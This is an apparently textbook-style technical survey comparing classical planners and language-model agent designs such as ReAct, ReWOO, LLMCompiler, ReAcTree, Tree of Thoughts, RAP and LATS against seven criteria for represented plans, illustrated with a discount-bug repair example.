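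A rating of "left to the model" does not mean that a system partly meets a criterion, because one model might follow the list in every run and another in none, and only experiments can tell them apart. Adding up the seven ratings also makes no sense, since a system with an excellent action model and no control does not partly follow a plan. In systems without a language model, wiring can count as code, and a human reader can take the model's place.

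A thermostat set to 20 degrees has a goal condition, which its wiring checks, but it meets none of the other criteria. Turning the dial changes what the heating does, but the dial setting describes a temperature, not a future action, so the thermostat has no plan that could control the heating. The thermostat constantly measures the room's temperature, but it compares the reading only with the goal, not with what a step in a plan should have achieved by then.

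A text can be a plan in several respects and still depend on its reader for the rest. A recipe pinned to a kitchen wall, for example, is a distinct structure with ordered steps, and anyone can copy it or cross out a line. But it controls nothing until a cook uses it, and even then the cook supplies the control, the monitoring and most of the action model, which includes knowing what folding in the flour requires and what it does to the batter. The recipe's author may have compared several versions before writing it down, but the cook can follow it without comparing anything.

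### An answer for every state

Some systems replace the sequence of steps with a table. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) describes a planner that generates universal plans, which specify a reaction for each anticipated situation. The planner gets a goal condition and operators but no particular initial state, so the plan cannot depend on one course of events. PLANEX's list of checks for the repair is a small example. Its five lines give a suitable response in all 16 possible states, including those the original four-step plan never passes through.

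Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), objected that such tables become impossibly large. He defines a universal plan as any function from possible situations to actions that the agent can execute immediately. With *n* independent yes-or-no sensors, there are 2ⁿ situations. Ginsberg then counts the possible universal plans for an agent with *a* primitive actions, which it may combine, and the circuits that one can build from *g* two-input gates:

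```
universal plans:          (2^a)^(2^n)
circuits, at most:        16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)
```

Each gate is one of 16 types, and each of the 2*g* + *a* connections can come from any of the *g* gates or *n* sensors. If every universal plan is to have a circuit, the second number must be at least as large as the first. Taking logarithms gives

4g + (2g + a) · log₂(g + n) ≥ a · 2ⁿ

so the number of gates has to grow exponentially with the number of sensors. Thirty sensors already allow more than a billion situations. Ginsberg does not object to preparing for likely events. His point is that an agent also has to be able to stop and think when something unlikely happens.

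The argument is sound for arbitrary functions, but useful ones may be far from arbitrary. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the same counting argument would prove vision impossible, since the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Ginsberg had used the example of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", where a table would have to cover more than 9! (362,880) arrangements. Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that copies any stack of blocks, and showed it working on a problem with 45 blocks and about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. Its central circuit has 152 gates. It uses a few movable markers to track the blocks that matter at the moment and ignores the others. However, Blockhead is helped by a visual system that reads block positions directly from the simulation, and by its markers, which serve as a memory that a pure function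 from sensor readings to actions would not have.

Schoppers's *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989) defends his tables as a trade of storage space for speed. *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, 2000) proves a limit on that trade for universal plans that reach the goal whenever it is reachable. No general method can keep such plans both small and fast (polynomial in size and running time) unless the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on NP, collapses, which most complexity theorists do not expect. Giving up either requirement makes the problem easy. One can store a gigantic decision tree and look up the answer quickly, or keep a small program that finds a shortest plan from the current state, outputs its first action and starts again after each step. So the debate is about how much structure a domain has, and the repair problem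 has plenty, since five lines cover its 16 states.

A bare table of this kind meets some of the criteria for a represented plan but not others. It is a distinct structure, and it has control, because changing an entry changes the action in that state. It has no step structure. Actions form a sequence only because each one leads to a state with its own entry. Schoppers's planner used an action model and foresight to fill in the table, but a programmer could have written the same entries by hand, and the finished table would not show which method was used.

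Monitoring is the hardest criterion to rate. If a colleague edits the shop's code after the tests have passed, both the table and PLANEX lead the agent to rerun the tests. Only PLANEX has a record of what should have happened, because its triangle table shows that `verify` was supposed to make `verified` true. The two systems behave identically here but get different ratings because the criterion covers what a system represents as well as what it does.

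### Pengi

Pengi, Agre and Chapman's program for playing the video game Pengo, goes further and uses no plans. The player is a penguin that kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them, and a kicked cube slides in a straight line until something stops it. In one situation that Agre and Chapman describe, no cube is lined up with the bee, but the penguin could kick one cube sideways so that it stops against another, in line with the bee, and then kick it at the bee.

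A planner might produce four steps: go to the left of the cube, kick it, go to the top of the cube, and kick it again. Pengi may well take the same four actions, but its visual system detects arrangements on the screen that call for certain actions, and a fixed logic circuit selects what to do now. It has no list of steps and does no simulation. Pengi makes the last kick because the cube is now lined up with the bee, whereas an executor with the four-step plan would make it because it had reached step four. At that point, Pengi does not need to represent the kick as completing a larger pattern.

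In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) call this kind of activity "apparently planful", a fair description of a plan that exists only in an observer's interpretation. Ginsberg classified the Pengi program as an approximate universal plan, meaning one that sometimes gives the wrong action. Chapman rejected the label. He wrote that Pengi involves no plans of any kind, and that it does not always respond to the same sensor readings in the same way because its visual system keeps some memory.

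Pengi meets almost none of the seven criteria. Its goals, such as killing certain bees, are built into the circuit and are not conditions that it could check separately. Choice by foresight is the hardest criterion to judge. Pengi does anticipate, in the sense that it kicks when a hit looks likely, and Agre and Chapman complained that readers had overlooked this. But the link between the arrangement on the screen and its likely result is in the wiring, and Pengi does not work out the results of several options and compare them. Agre and Chapman report that it still plays a "pretty decent" game, though it does silly things in situations for which they had not yet wired it. They thought that a harder version of Pengo might require a plan, probably in something like natural language, for the tricky situations that the circuit could not handle.

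### Rating a classical planner

The classical planner meets most of the criteria comfortably, but its rating depends on what surrounds it:

| Criterion | Planner alone | With a simple executor | With an execution monitor such as PLANEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct structure | met by code | met by code | met by code |
| Goal condition | met by code | met by code | met by code |
| Action model | met by code | met by code | met by code |
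| Step structure | met by code | met by code | met by code |
| Choice by foresight | met by code | met by code | met by code |
| Control | absent | met by code | met by code |
| Monitoring and revision | absent | absent | met by code |

A planner on its own only outputs a plan. Editing that plan would change nothing in the world, so the control criterion is not met. Adding an executor that runs the steps in order meets it, but also produces the robot that Kaelbling warned about, which would go on to run the tests even if the new test file had vanished.

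The planners vary in step structure more than their ratings show, since a forward search returns only the order of the steps and other planners record more. Foresight is easy to confirm in all of them. If someone changes the description of `write-test` so that it no longer adds `test`, the planner stops choosing that step because it no longer leads toward the goal.

"Met by code" means that a program does the job, though the job may be narrow. PLANEX, for example, detects only surprises that change a fact in its table. Such a monitor would miss Agre and Chapman's example of putting trousers on over shoes, which may violate no precondition.

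## Acting step by step and writing the plan first

A classical planner finishes its plan before the first action. Many language-model agents instead choose each action after seeing the result of the previous one, and if they write a plan at all, they do so as they act. Other designs have the model write the whole plan at the start, and they differ mainly in how much of that plan the program can read.

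### The ReAct loop

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, start from a set A of actions that an agent can take, such as opening a file. They enlarge it with L, the set of all pieces of text:

Â = A ∪ L

At step *t* the model receives the context cₜ, which is the transcript so far, and its output is one element of the enlarged set:

âₜ ~ π( · | cₜ)

If the output is an ordinary action, the program runs it and adds the action and the resulting observation to the transcript. If the output is free text, which Yao and colleagues call a thought, the program only adds it to the transcript, so cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ). A thought doesn't change anything outside the agent or produce an observation, so it can affect later actions only by being in the model's input.

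In the original experiments, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, learned the format from a few worked examples in its prompt. In these examples, people had typed their thoughts between their actions. Some thoughts recalled a fact or noted progress, and others listed upcoming steps, in the form "I need to search x, find y, then find z".

On the repair example, a ReAct agent might produce this:

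| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| I need to find the discount code, test an order of exactly $100, fix the code and rerun the tests. | `find_text "discount"` | `pricing.py`, line 12 |
| | `read_file pricing.py` | `if subtotal > 100: ...` |
| The comparison leaves out exactly 100. Test first. | `edit_file test_pricing.py` | saved |
| | `run_tests` | 1 failed |
| The new test fails, as it should. Now the fix. | `edit_file pricing.py` | saved |
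| | `run_tests` | all passed |

The first thought is a plan that lists all four stages of the repair in order, but the program treats it as a string of characters. The program extracts the action and its arguments from each output so that it can run them, and copies the thought into the transcript. If someone edited the first thought to put the fix before the test, the program would handle it the same way. The model would receive different text in its next call and might change the order of its actions.

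### Early evidence about the thoughts

Yao and colleagues measured how much thoughts helped in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks, such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. They made six prompts for each type of task and tried them on 134 games. They also tested Act, which used the same worked examples with the thoughts removed. ReAct succeeded in 71% of games with its best prompts, 57% on average and 48% with its worst. Act succeeded in 45% at best. It often failed because it didn't break the goal into parts or lost track of the state of the room. BUTLER, an earlier agent trained on 100,000 expert runs for each type of task, succeeded in 37%.

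In another condition, the thoughts covered only the state of the room and what remained to be done. The best result fell to 53%, so other kinds of thought mattered too. These included both subgoals and guesses about where a household object was likely to be, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, repeated the ALFWorld test with newer models and changed the worked examples in several ways. In one version, all the thoughts came at the start of the example. In another, placebo thoughts with no information about the task replaced the real ones. In a third, both examples showed a different type of task from the one that the agent had to do. The success rates, in percent, were:

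| Model | Original examples | Thoughts at the start | Placebo thoughts | Examples of another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 6.6 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that ReAct's performance comes from the similarity between the examples and the task, not from alternating thoughts and actions or from the content of the thoughts. They maintain this view in a later journal paper, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (2025).

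The last column supports them strongly. GPT-3.5 Instruct also fell from 18% to 0% on simple placing tasks when the examples showed heating tasks, which include placing an object, so a lack of relevant commands in the examples does not seem to account for the drop. The placebo column is more mixed. Claude 3 Opus won about 34 of 60 games with real thoughts and 18 with placebo thoughts, which is hard to explain if the content of thoughts makes no difference. The researchers changed only the examples and did not edit a thought in the middle of a run to see whether the next action changed, so the study does not directly test whether an agent follows its own plan.

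These models are all several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But for the three GPT models, putting all the guidance first raised the success rate by 17 to 20 percentage points. This was an early hint that a plan written in advance could work at least as well as thoughts written along the way.

### A plan that only the model reads

The simplest way to get a model to plan first is to ask it to. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adds to each question a prompt that begins, "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem". The prompt also includes an instruction to carry out the plan step by step. The model returns the plan and the solution as one text, and a second call extracts the final answer.

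Asking for a plan made only a modest difference by itself. On six sets of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 averaged 72.9% with this prompt and 70.4% with the older "Let's think step by step". A longer version, which also told the model to list the variables and take care with the calculations, reached 76.7%. Wang and colleagues designed the method to prevent missing steps. In samples of 100 problems, missing-step errors fell from 12 to 10 with the short prompt and to 7 with the long one.

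The researchers examined 100 outputs and found a plan in 90 of them. The program treated the other ten the same way because it never checks whether an output contains a plan.

For the repair, the model might write a good plan and then describe steps it never carried out. The method provides no tools, so the model would have to correct a comparison it had never read.

### Handing out the steps

A program can do more with a plan if it divides the text into steps. A common design uses separate calls for planning, execution and replanning:

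1. A planner call receives the task and returns a numbered list.
2. The program splits the list and gives the next item to an executor, often a ReAct loop with its own tools.
3. The executor returns a report.
4. A replanner call receives the task, the list and the reports, and returns either a new list of remaining steps or a final answer.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until it gets a final answer or reaches a limit.

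According to *ReAcTree* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), two early systems, AdaPlanner and DEPS, use feedback to revise both an overall plan and the next step.

The program reads only where each item ends and which item comes next. That is enough to prevent it from sending the executor "Fix the comparison" before "Write a test for an order of exactly $100". If the executor then finds that the shop also calculates the discount in its invoice code, the replanner can add a step for the second file, and the program will send that step when its turn comes.

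This kind of replanning depends on accurate reports from the executor. If the executor reports that it has saved the test when it has not, a replanner without tools cannot find out. PLANEX, the execution monitor for STRIPS, would instead look up whether the fact `test` was true, though something would have to keep that fact up to date. Reconsidering the plan after every step also takes a model call, and an agent that keeps rewriting its list loses some of the stability that Bratman valued in plans. Replanning only after a failure takes fewer model calls, but some part of the system then has to recognise the failure.

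### Steps that name earlier results

*ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), short for "reasoning without observation", was designed to avoid sending the growing transcript back to the model at every step. A single model call, the Planner, writes all the steps before any tool runs. Each step has a description in English, a tool call, and a name for the result, such as `#E1`, that later tool calls can use. A Worker then runs the tools and replaces each name with its result. Another model call, the Solver, receives the task with all the descriptions and results, and writes the answer.

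Suppose that the agent has four tools for the repair, and that `WriteTest` and `Patch` each use a model to write code and then save it to a file. A ReWOO plan could look like this:

```
Plan: Find the code that calculates the discount.
#E1 = Locate[discount calculation]

Plan: Write a test for an order of exactly 100 dollars.
#E2 = WriteTest[exactly 100 dollars gets the discount, code: #E1]

Plan: Correct the discount code.
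#E3 = Patch[give the discount from 100 dollars upward, code: #E1]

Plan: Run the tests.
#E4 = RunTests[all]
```

The program can parse more of this plan than of a numbered list. It can identify which tool each step uses and that the second and third steps need the result of the first. It passes the English descriptions to the Solver without using them.

The saving in input can be large. Let C be the length of the instructions, S that of the worked examples and Q that of the task. If a ReAct agent takes *k* steps and step *j* adds rⱼ tokens to the transcript, the total input is

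k(C + S + Q) + Σⱼ (k − j) rⱼ

because every later call includes step *j* again. ReWOO needs roughly

2(C + Q) + S + Σⱼ pⱼ

where pⱼ is the length of step *j*'s description and result. With ten steps of 500 tokens each and 1,000 tokens for C, S and Q together, the first formula gives 32,500 tokens and the second at most 7,000. This leaves out any models that the tools themselves call. Counting those as well, Xu and colleagues found that ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct on average across six public benchmarks, with accuracy 4.4 percentage points higher.

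An agent can do better without looking at its results. Xu and colleagues examined 100 failures of each method on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and found bad reasoning in 76 of the ReAct failures and 51 of the ReWOO ones. After an unhelpful search, ReAct often kept switching back and forth between tools until it ran out of room. ReWOO cannot get into such a loop because its list of steps is finite.

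A plan written first also cannot react to unexpected results. In one sample run, the task was to name the artist who featured on a song by the singer Melanie C. The first step searched Wikipedia for the singer and found no page. The next step passed the error message to a language model, which still produced the right name, presumably from its training. The plan had assumed that the search would return a useful page, and no part of the program checked whether it did. Other runs failed, for example when a plan relied on finding a person's age on a page that did not give it.

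Some tasks are almost impossible to plan completely in advance. In ALFWorld, an agent may have to put a vase in a safe without knowing where any vase is. Xu and colleagues point out that the Planner would have to list every place to look, so the plan would be as long as the longest possible search.

### A graph for the program to run

ReWOO works through its steps in order, even when two of them could run together. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, describe LLMCompiler, which treats the steps as a graph. A planner call writes the tool calls, and a component called the Task Fetching Unit sends each one off as soon as the results it needs are available. This component is ordinary code. The repair plan becomes:

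```
$1 = locate("discount calculation")
$2 = write_test("exactly 100 dollars gets the discount", "$1")
$3 = patch("give the discount from 100 dollars upward", "$1")
$4 = run_tests("all")
$5 = finish()
```

As a dependency graph, with an arrow wherever one step uses another's result, the four tool calls are:

```
locate ──→ write_test
   └─────→ patch

run_tests      (no arrows)
```

Because code runs the graph, the agent completes the steps that the planner wrote. Kim and colleagues tested this with film recommendations that required eight searches. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 85% of ReAct runs gave an answer before finishing all eight, while 99% of LLMCompiler runs completed them. Accuracy was 68.6% for ReAct, 72.5% for ReAct with extra instructions against stopping early, and 77.1% for LLMCompiler. LLMCompiler was also 3.7 times as fast as ReAct with the extra instructions.

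LLMCompiler can also replan. The `finish` step calls a model, which either gives the final answer or sends the results back to the planner for a new graph. One question was what government position the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* had held. The planner could first write a search for the actress and then, once it had her name, write a search for the position. On sequential questions like this, LLMCompiler scored 26.3%, compared with 23.1% for ReAct with the extra instructions.

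In a streaming version, each tool call starts as soon as the planner has written it and its inputs are ready, so the program can act before the plan is complete. This cut the average time on one benchmark from about 22 to 17 seconds.

### Data dependencies and causal links

The repair graph mistakenly leaves `run_tests` unconnected to the other steps, so the program starts it immediately, alongside `locate`. The old tests all pass because none covers an order of exactly 100 dollars. The program then writes the new test and patches the code. The final call receives four results, including "all passed", and may well report a verified repair even though no test has run on the new code.

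The cause is the kind of dependency that the graph records. An arrow in LLMCompiler is a data dependency, meaning that one step uses the output of another as its input. The planner's instructions provide no other way to mark a dependency. Writing the test is necessary for checking the patch, but it passes no data to `run_tests`. It changes a file, and `run_tests` reads the file. Causal links cover this sort of relation as well:

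| Earlier step → later step | Data dependency | Causal link |
|---|---|---|
| `locate` → `write_test` | yes, the code found | yes, `located` |
| `locate` → `patch` | yes, the code found | yes, `located` |
| `write_test` → `run_tests` | no | yes, `test` |
| `patch` → `run_tests` | no | yes, `patched` |

A developer can force the right order by giving `run_tests` two extra inputs and having the planner fill them with `$2` and `$3`. But the arrows still do not record what the earlier steps were for, so if a colleague has already written the test, the program cannot detect that `write_test` is unnecessary.

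Stored results also stay the same when the facts they record become false. If somebody deletes the new test file, `$2` still contains the message the tool returned when it saved the file. The program also cannot detect the threat from a second `patch` after `run_tests`, because in the graph that patch is only another step that uses `$1`.

ReWOO records the same data dependencies but avoids the mistake here because its Worker runs the steps in list order and `RunTests` comes last. The order alone does not explain why `RunTests` needs to come last.

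Neither plan contains preconditions, effects or a goal condition. `Patch` has an input and an output, but the plan does not describe what must be true before it runs or what it changes. The customer's complaint appears elsewhere in each system's input, so a model, but not the program, can compare the final result with the complaint.

### Subgoals in a tree

ReAcTree combines the ReAct loop with a structure that the program runs. Besides acting and writing thoughts, the model has a third option, which is to expand the tree. It outputs a list of subgoals in ordinary language and one of three control-flow types:

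- A sequence runs the subgoals in order and stops with a failure as soon as one fails.
- A fallback also runs them in order but stops with a success as soon as one succeeds.
- A parallel node runs all of them, in fact one after another, and takes a majority vote on whether the whole has succeeded.

Each subgoal goes to a new ReAct-style agent with its own transcript, and that agent can expand the tree further. For the repair, the result might be:

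```
Fix the discount bug
└─ sequence
   ├─ Find the code that calculates the discount
   ├─ Write a test for an order of exactly $100
   ├─ Make the new test pass
   │  └─ fallback
   │     ├─ Correct the comparison in pricing.py
   │     └─ Correct the way the code adds up the order
   └─ Run all the tests
```

Here the program can read the order of the steps, their hierarchy and what to do after a failure. If the agent that writes the test reports a failure, the sequence stops and no agent edits `pricing.py`. If correcting the comparison fails, the program moves on to the next option without calling a model to replan.

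The program counts a subgoal as successful when its agent outputs "done", and as failed when the agent reports a failure or reaches a limit on the number of decisions. It doesn't separately check whether the subgoal has been achieved, so the sequence continues even if an agent outputs "done" without saving the test.

Choi and colleagues tested ReAcTree on 100 simulated household tasks. With Qwen 2.5, an open model with 72 billion parameters, it completed 61% of them, while ReAct completed 31%. Both agents could look up past examples and the places where they had seen objects. Without these memories, the figures were 31% and 13%, so the tree itself seems to help. It did not help a much smaller version of the model. Without the memories, that version completed 2% of the tasks with the tree and 7% with ReAct.

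With sequences as the only control-flow type, the large model's success rate was 46%. Adding fallbacks raised it to 61%, and adding parallel nodes brought no further gain. Fallbacks are useful in these tasks because an agent often has to look for an object in several rooms.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that ReAcTree cannot revise subgoals that the model has chosen badly. Of the 39 failures they analysed, only 4 came from missing or wrong subgoals, while 25 came from poor searches or mistakes in carrying out a subgoal, and the rest came from vague instructions.

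### Code or a model as executor

Agre and Chapman's two views of plans reappear in these designs. LLMCompiler treats the plan as a program. If someone changes "100 dollars" to "200 dollars" in the call to `write_test`, the tool receives "200 dollars" regardless of the customer's complaint. When a model executes the plan in a loop, each item works more like a spoken instruction. The executor might test 100 instead because 200 does not match the complaint. It might also fix the bug while writing the test, since it has the tools to do so, and leave nothing for the next step.

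A literal executor is more predictable, but it also carries out the planner's mistakes. In three cases, LLMCompiler's planner used the wrong identifier for an earlier result, and the program ran the faulty graph as written. A flexible executor can recover from such mistakes. On HotpotQA, ReAct sometimes recovered from a failed search by trying another name for the same person or thing, and it did better than LLMCompiler on those questions. But they made up less than 3% of the questions, and on about 10% ReAct got stuck repeating searches, usually without success. These figures are for Llama 2, a 2023 model, and would probably be different with a better one.

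Many systems enforce part of the plan with code and leave the rest to a model. ReWOO's Worker is code, but one of its tools is a language model. When a step uses that tool, the program guarantees only that the step runs and that the model receives the right text. In the replanning loop and in ReAcTree, code determines which step comes next, but a model determines what happens during the step and can depart from the plan. A later section covers experiments on how closely models follow the plan within a step.

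### Ratings

The ratings for the replanning loop apply when its executor is a model. The ratings for ReAcTree apply once the model has expanded the tree, because until then ReAcTree is an ordinary ReAct agent.

| Criterion | ReAct | Plan-and-Solve | Replanning loop | ReWOO | LLMCompiler | ReAcTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct structure | left to the model | left to the model | met by code | met by code | met by code | met by code |
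| Goal condition | left to the model | left to the model | left to the model | left to the model | left to the model | left to the model |
| Action model | left to the model | left to the model | left to the model | left to the model | left to the model | left to the model |
| Step structure | left to the model | left to the model | met by code | met by code | met by code | met by code |
| Choice by foresight | left to the model | left to the model | left to the model | left to the model | left to the model | left to the model |
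| Control | left to the model | left to the model | left to the model | met by code | met by code | left to the model |
| Monitoring and revision | left to the model | absent | left to the model | absent | left to the model | left to the model |

Here, "met by code" applies only to the form of a plan. The program can guarantee that the plan is a list or a graph that it can store and edit, but not that the steps are good, because a model wrote every one.

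Control is the hardest rating to assign. It depends on whether the action changes to match an edited step. In the replanning loop and ReAcTree, deleting a step guarantees that the program will not pass it to a model. But a model still reads each remaining step and chooses the action, so editing a step does not guarantee a matching action.

In each of these designs, the program receives only one plan, so foresight is left to the model. The model may compare alternatives in a thought or in its internal computation before it writes the plan, but none of the designs requires this. ReAcTree's fallback does involve several options, but it compares them by trying them. A failed attempt may only waste a step, such as opening an extra cupboard, but some actions, such as slicing an apple, can't be undone to try another option.

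## Tree search over thoughts and actions

A ReAct agent takes the first action the model writes, and LLMCompiler runs the first graph, whereas a tree-search agent compares several candidates before it continues. This brings it closer to a classical planner on the fifth criterion, choice by foresight. How close depends on whether the agent predicts the results of its options or learns them by trying the options first.

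### Tree of Thoughts

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, define a state as the problem plus the thoughts written so far:

s = [x, z₁, ..., zᵢ]

A thought can be a word, a line or a paragraph, depending on the task. In the Game of 24, where a player has to make 24 from four numbers using each number once, a thought is one equation. The search goes through these steps:

1. Propose. For each state it has kept, the program asks the model for possible next equations and the numbers that each would leave.
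2. Evaluate. The program asks the model, three times per candidate, whether the remaining numbers can reach 24. The possible answers are "sure", "maybe" and "impossible".
3. Keep the best. The program keeps the five candidates with the highest ratings and drops the others.
4. Repeat. After three rounds, the model writes out the full answer from the best remaining state.

With the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, part of the tree might look like this:

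```
4 9 10 13
├─ 13 - 9 = 4     left: 4 4 10     sure
│  └─ 10 - 4 = 6     left: 4 6     sure
│     └─ 4 × 6 = 24
├─ 10 - 4 = 6     left: 6 9 13     maybe
└─ 4 + 9 = 13     left: 10 13 13   impossible
```

The ratings are predictions of whether a branch can lead to a solution. To rate the numbers 4, 4 and 10, the model may try a combination or two, or judge that the numbers are too small or too large. Changing the first rating from "sure" to "impossible" would make the program favour other branches, so the design passes the test for choice by foresight, though the predictions may still be poor.

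Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games in May 2023. With chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes its intermediate steps in one go, GPT-4 solved 4%. About 60% of these attempts had already failed after the first equation. Tree of Thoughts solved 45% when it kept one candidate per round and 74% when it kept five. These early results don't show what current models can do.

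This version never returns to a candidate it has dropped. For small crosswords, Yao and colleagues instead used depth-first search, which follows the most promising branch until the model rates one of the remaining clues impossible to fill, and then backtracks. It solved 4 of 20 puzzles, compared with 1 of 20 without backtracking. Some of the ratings were wrong. For example, GPT-4 took "agend", an obsolete word in one puzzle, for a misspelling of "agenda". When the program ignored the "impossible" ratings, it found the correct solutions to three puzzles that the normal search had missed, but it usually failed to choose them as its output.

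The method can also choose between plans in the everyday sense. In a writing task, the model wrote five short plans for a passage and voted for the best, then wrote five passages from that plan and voted again. Some of the researchers compared 100 pairs of passages blind, and preferred the passages written this way in 41 pairs and the chain-of-thought passages in 21.

### Choosing where to look next

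Monte Carlo tree search spreads its effort less evenly. It starts at the root again and again, and each pass has four phases:

1. Selection. The program walks down the existing tree to a leaf.
2. Expansion. It adds several possible next steps below that leaf.
3. Simulation. It continues from there to an end point or a depth limit.
4. Back-propagation. It uses the result to update the value of every step along the path.

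Two well-known designs use it with language models. One is RAP, short for "reasoning via planning", which Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) present in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*. The other is LATS, from Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*. During selection, both choose the step *a* from state *s* with the highest value of

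Q(s, a) + w · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Here Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the step's value, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, and N(s, a) is the number of visits to the state the step leads to. The first term favours steps that have done well, the second favours steps the search has rarely visited, and the weight *w* sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose that an agent has found the discount bug and written the test, and that the search has visited this state ten times. With *w* = 1, the scores for three possible patches could be:

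| Patch | Visits | Average value | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change `>` to `>=` | 6 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| Change `100` to `99` | 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| Change how the code adds up the order | 1 | 0.20 | 1.52 | 1.72 |

The search selects the third patch because it has only one visit, even though its average is the lowest. If this pass fails with a value of 0, the patch's average falls to (0.20 + 0) / 2 = 0.10. Its score drops to about 1.20, and the next pass selects the second patch. With *w* = 0.2, the search would have selected the first patch instead of the third.

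### What supplies the next state

In RAP, the model predicts the next state. One of its test domains was Blocksworld, a standard planning problem about rearranging stacks of blocks. The program lists the legal moves, the model predicts what a move would change, and the program adds the new facts to the state and removes those that no longer hold. This closely resembles applying a classical operator, except that the model works out the add and delete lists for each move. The reward for a move combines the probability the model gives it with the number of goal conditions the predicted state meets.

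With LLaMA-33B, a small model by current standards, RAP solved 64% of Blocksworld problems with solutions of two, four or six steps, while chain-of-thought prompting almost always failed. RAP searches only over states that the model predicts, so if the model wrongly predicts that a block is clear, every later state on that branch can contain the same mistake.

LATS gets the next state from the environment. The model proposes several actions, and the environment returns an observation for each. The model then uses the observation to score each branch, and the program combines this score with a measure of agreement among the model's samples. If an attempt fails, the model writes a reflection on it, which goes into its input for later attempts.

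The search must therefore be able to return to an earlier state. Zhou and colleagues restrict LATS to tasks where this is feasible, and note that for many language tasks it only requires pasting the earlier text back into the model's input. That resets the model but not the files it has edited. To try a second patch on the shop's code, the scaffold also has to restore `pricing.py`. Version control makes that easy, but an email sent to a customer can't be taken back.

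### Predicting and trying

An agent with three candidate patches could predict the test results for each and apply only the most promising one. It could also apply each patch in turn, run the tests, restore the file, and then keep a patch that passed. Trying the patches is often more reliable because the agent uses actual test results instead of predictions. But as with ReAcTree's fallbacks, the agent compares the options only after acting, so this does not count as choice by foresight.

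Yao and colleagues also gave chain-of-thought prompting 100 attempts at each Game of 24 puzzle and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt was correct. The success rate rose from 4% to 49%, so repetition alone could account for much, but not all, of tree search's improvement to 74%.

LATS relies more on trying actions than on predicting their results. With GPT-4, it solved 92.7% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. With GPT-3.5, it doubled ReAct's score on HotpotQA, but the environment in that test had access to the correct answers. When a search can check whether an answer is right, extra attempts help regardless of how well it predicts their results.

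The distinction depends on which actions count as real. If LATS tests patches on a copy of the code and the agent then changes the live shop, the results from the copy are predictions about the shop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version suited to this use, in which the search runs for perhaps 50 to 200 passes and then selects the first action with the most visits.

### Comparison with classical search

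Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, matches the parts of these designs to those of ordinary search programs. The correspondence is close, but a model or an environment often does what operators and code do in a planner. For RAP, the table describes the Blocksworld version:

| Part | Classical forward search | Tree of Thoughts | RAP | LATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
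| Node | set of true facts | problem and thoughts so far | predicted state | task, actions and observations so far |
| Successor function | code applies every applicable operator | model proposes a few thoughts | code lists the moves, model predicts the results | model proposes actions, environment returns results |
| Goal test | code checks the goal facts | none in the Game of 24 search, which stops after three rounds | comparison of the predicted state with the goal | success signal from the environment |
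| Heuristic | calculated from the operators | model's ratings | probability of the move and goal conditions met | model's score and agreement among samples |
| Duplicate detection | same facts, same state | none | none | none |

Sharon lists a programmatic check of the final equation as the goal test for the Game of 24. However, the search in Yao and colleagues' pseudocode does not use that check, which is instead used to score the experiment. A goal test can also be too weak. For example, changing `100` to `99` in the shop's code makes the test for an order of exactly $100 pass, but it also gives the discount to a $99.50 order.

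The search wastes effort because it doesn't detect duplicates. In the Game of 24 example, it can calculate 13 − 9 and then 10 − 4, or do the same two subtractions in the other order. Both orders leave 4 and 6, but the search treats them as different nodes and may evaluate the same numbers twice. A program could easily compare lists of numbers, but according to Sharon, reliably recognising that two longer texts describe the same situation is an open problem.

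### Invalid steps and missing steps

A search is sound if every solution it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a solution whenever one exists. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024), in *Thought of Search*, show that Tree of Thoughts, RAP and LATS are neither. A 2026 follow-up, *Automating Thought of Search* by Cao, Katz and colleagues, states what each property requires of a successor function, where T(s) is the set of steps that are really possible from *s*, with their true results:

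```
sound:      succ(s) ⊆ T(s)
complete:   succ(s) ⊇ T(s)
```

A model can violate both conditions, by proposing invalid steps and by omitting necessary ones. If it writes "13 − 9 = 5", the tree contains a state that the player cannot reach, and any solution below it is invalid. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair allows up to six results, so there are up to 36 first equations, of which the model proposes only a few. Keeping five candidates per round would make the search incomplete even if the model listed all 36. Sharon adds that a model may propose different steps when the program expands the same state again, whereas most completeness proofs assume that a state's successors stay the same.

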